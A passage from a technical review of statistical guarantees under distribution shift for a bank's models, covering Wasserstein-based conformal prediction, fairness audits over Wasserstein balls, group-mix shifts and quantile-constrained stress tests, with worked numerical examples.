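where f_max is the highest density of the old errors. The reason is geometric. If the two cumulative curves are g apart at τ, the old curve needs a stretch of at least g/f_max to close the gap, because its slope never exceeds f_max. The area between the curves is therefore at least that of a triangle, g²/(2f_max), and this area is W_1.

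Suppose the old errors are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, so f_max is 1 when errors are measured in thousands of dollars. A W_1 of 0.005, or $5, allows a gap of 0.1, so coverage could fall from 90% to 80%. It falls that far if the errors just below τ move just above it. If instead every error rises by $5, coverage falls by only half a percentage point.

The square root magnifies small sampling errors. Xu and colleagues give a finite-sample version, but they prove only that its constants exist and don't give their values. If no error can exceed $1,000, the bank can instead use the explicit margin from the quantile bands, which is 0.086 for 1,000 defaults in each year. With that margin, the limit on the coverage gap is √0.172, or 0.41, even if the two samples are identical. Lowering the limit to 0.02 would take about 184 million defaults a year.

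The bank would make much better use of the same data by counting how many of the new defaults' true costs fall inside their intervals. It already needs those costs to compute the new errors. With 1,000 new defaults, the count gives a lower limit on coverage about 0.04 below the observed share, at 95% confidence. The Wasserstein bound therefore isn't a practical certificate at these sample sizes.

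It is more useful as a training objective. Xu and colleagues separate the shift into a part due to the features and a part due to the relation between features and outcomes, then try to reduce both. They assume several training populations, such as different regions, and a test population that is an unknown mixture of them. Their algorithm, WR-CP, works as follows:

1. Estimate the density of the features in each training population and in the calibration data.
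2. Reweight the calibration errors by the ratio of these densities, so that the features match one training population at a time.
3. Compute W_1 between the reweighted errors and that population's own errors.
4. Train the model to minimise its prediction loss plus a penalty proportional to the sum of these distances.
5. At test time, reweight the calibration errors to match the test features and take τ from the result.

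On six data sets covering aircraft noise, traffic speeds and the spread of epidemics, WR-CP had an average coverage gap of 3.2%, and its intervals were 37% narrower than those of a method that protects against the worst mixture. Ordinary conformal prediction gave even narrower intervals, but its coverage was further from the target. W_1 was a good indicator of the coverage gap, with rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Total variation distance, which ignores how far apart the errors are, was a better indicator on only one data set.

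WR-CP doesn't guarantee coverage, whereas the worst-case method does for any mixture of the training populations. WR-CP also depends on density estimates, which are unreliable with many features. On Seattle traffic data, reweighting alone made coverage worse. The theory's bound separating the two kinds of shift depends on the largest ratio of a difference in the model's errors to a difference in expected outcomes. If two cases have the same expected outcome but different errors, that ratio is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

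### Auditing fairness over a Wasserstein ball

Group fairness compares a model's decisions between groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires two groups to have equal approval rates. Ehyaei and colleagues ask how large the difference could become in any population within a Wasserstein distance δ of the sample. They trust the recorded groups and outcomes completely, so only the other features can shift.

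To increase the difference most cheaply, one moves rejected members of one group and approved members of the other across the decision boundary. The audit algorithm, DRUNE, has two stages:

1. Compute each person's distance to the decision boundary.
2. Move people across it in order of effect per unit of cost, until the average squared distance moved reaches δ². The last person may count as a fraction.

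Suppose the bank has 500 applicants in each group, and 400 of the 1,000 are candidates for such a move, with distances of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on up to 2 standard deviations. With δ = 0.01, the budget is enough to move about 22 people, which adds 4.5 percentage points to the difference in approval rates. When applicants lie all the way up to the boundary, the increase grows like δ^(2/3), so even a small δ has a noticeable effect. The effect can be larger for small groups, because each person who crosses changes their group's approval rate by more.

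Extending this to a statement about the population is harder. One route is to choose δ large enough that the ball around the sample contains the population distribution. The required radius shrinks slowly, at the rate N^(−1/d) for N people and d features. For 100,000 people and 25 features, this is 0.63 before any constant factor. The printed formula also has the confidence term in the wrong place, so higher confidence would need a smaller ball.

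Ehyaei and colleagues' main theorem uses a different approach and gives a guarantee only for the fairness measure. It requires N to exceed (A/δ)² for a constant A, so the smallest usable δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, regardless of the number of features. But A depends on an unspecified number λ. If λ were 1 and the two groups were equally large, A would be at least 2,270 at 95% confidence, and δ = 0.01 would require over 50 billion people.

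The theorem also covers less than the surrounding text suggests. As printed, it guarantees that the worst case over the ball around the sample is at least the unfairness in the population the sample came from. It doesn't cover populations that have shifted away from that one. A companion result compares this worst case with the worst case over a ball around the population, but it only limits how pessimistic the audit can be. If the bank only wants a limit for the present population, two ordinary confidence intervals, one for each group's approval rate, are enough. With 500 people in each group, they give a margin of 0.12 on the difference between the rates at 90% confidence.

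In practice, the audit performed better than its theorem guarantees. Ehyaei and colleagues treated the whole HELOC data set as the population, drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people, trained a support vector machine each time, and ran the audit with δ = 0.01. The audited value usually exceeded the true unfairness. This supports using DRUNE to compare models, but no guarantee covers δ = 0.01 at that sample size.

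*Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) measures how far the data would have to move for a model's predictions to become fair. Its test relies on the large-sample distribution of that distance.

### Shifts in the mix of groups

A Wasserstein ball contains many changes that a bank has no reason to expect. Taturyan and colleagues, whose result on individual fairness came up earlier, get a far more usable guarantee for groups by allowing only one kind of shift. In Taturyan and colleagues' framework the share π of one group changes, while everything within each group stays the same. If the model approves a share r₀ of one group and r₁ of the other, the overall approval rate is

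$$r_0+\pi\,(r_1-r_0).$$

The slope of this line is the demographic parity gap, so a model satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall approval rate doesn't depend on the mix of groups. In the paper's example, the model approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other. If the second group grows from 30% to 60% of applicants, the overall approval rate falls from 68% to 56%.

The bank only has to estimate two approval rates from data, one for each group. With 500 applicants in each group, it knows both rates to within 0.061 with 90% confidence, and therefore knows the overall rate to within 0.061 for every possible mix of the groups at once. Of the guarantees in this section that cover a range of future populations, this is the easiest to obtain with ordinary sample sizes. It doesn't depend on the number of features or the type of model.

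Taturyan and colleagues also explain why a general ball would be a poor substitute. If one group makes up 20% of the training data, a Kullback–Leibler ball that covers every share from 10% to 90% needs a radius of 1.15. A ball that large also includes populations with arbitrarily corrupted features and outcomes, and those populations determine the worst case.

The STABLE training method fits models to differently weighted versions of the data, then mixes them so that the approval rate stays near a chosen level for every share π in a range. The theorem for the mixture bounds the parity gap by the sum of the training tolerance and error terms with unspecified constants, divided by the standard deviation of π. If π is spread evenly between 10% and 90%, its standard deviation is 0.23, so guaranteeing a parity gap of at most 0.05 requires that sum to be less than 0.012. The bank can avoid relying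 on this theorem by measuring the finished model's two approval rates on held-out applicants.

On census income data and the COMPAS records, STABLE kept the rate closer to the chosen level than its competitors did, though it sometimes lost more accuracy. Taturyan and colleagues then trained it on data from California and applied it to 11 other US states. Its rate was again the closest to the target but still varied with the racial mix. People of the same racial group differ between states, so the assumption that only the mix changes does not hold.

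### Stress tests with a chosen shift

A bank can also specify a change to the input distribution and see how the model responds. *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this. The bank sets new values for chosen quantiles of a feature, finds the closest distribution with those values, and runs the model on the result. The method keeps the dependence between features, so people who rank high on both income and debt still do.

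Suppose applicants' debt ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and the bank wants to raise the median from 0.40 to 0.45. The closest distribution in W_2 with that median raises every ratio between 0.40 and 0.45 to 0.45 and leaves the rest unchanged. Its W_2 distance from the original is only 0.007, but 6.25% of applicants now have exactly the same ratio. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore offer a smoother version that fits increasing polynomials. If the bank specifies a new mean instead, the closest distribution in W_2 shifts every ratio by the same amount.

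*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026), by Monteiro and Loubes, continues this line of work on black-box models. Such tests need neither a Lipschitz constant nor access to the model's internals. Once the bank chooses the constraint, the data determine the perturbed population and the model's outputs on it.

If the bank fixes the change as a rule before looking at the data, such as adding 0.05 to every debt ratio, sampling error is small. With 1,000 applicants and scores between 0 and 1, the average score after the change is within 0.039 of its population value with 90% confidence. If the rule depends on the sample, for example because the bank must first estimate the median, the margin must also allow for error in that estimate. In both cases the result applies only to the chosen change, and another population at the same distance could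 affect the model much more. To measure the change in accuracy, the bank must also assume how the outcomes would respond.
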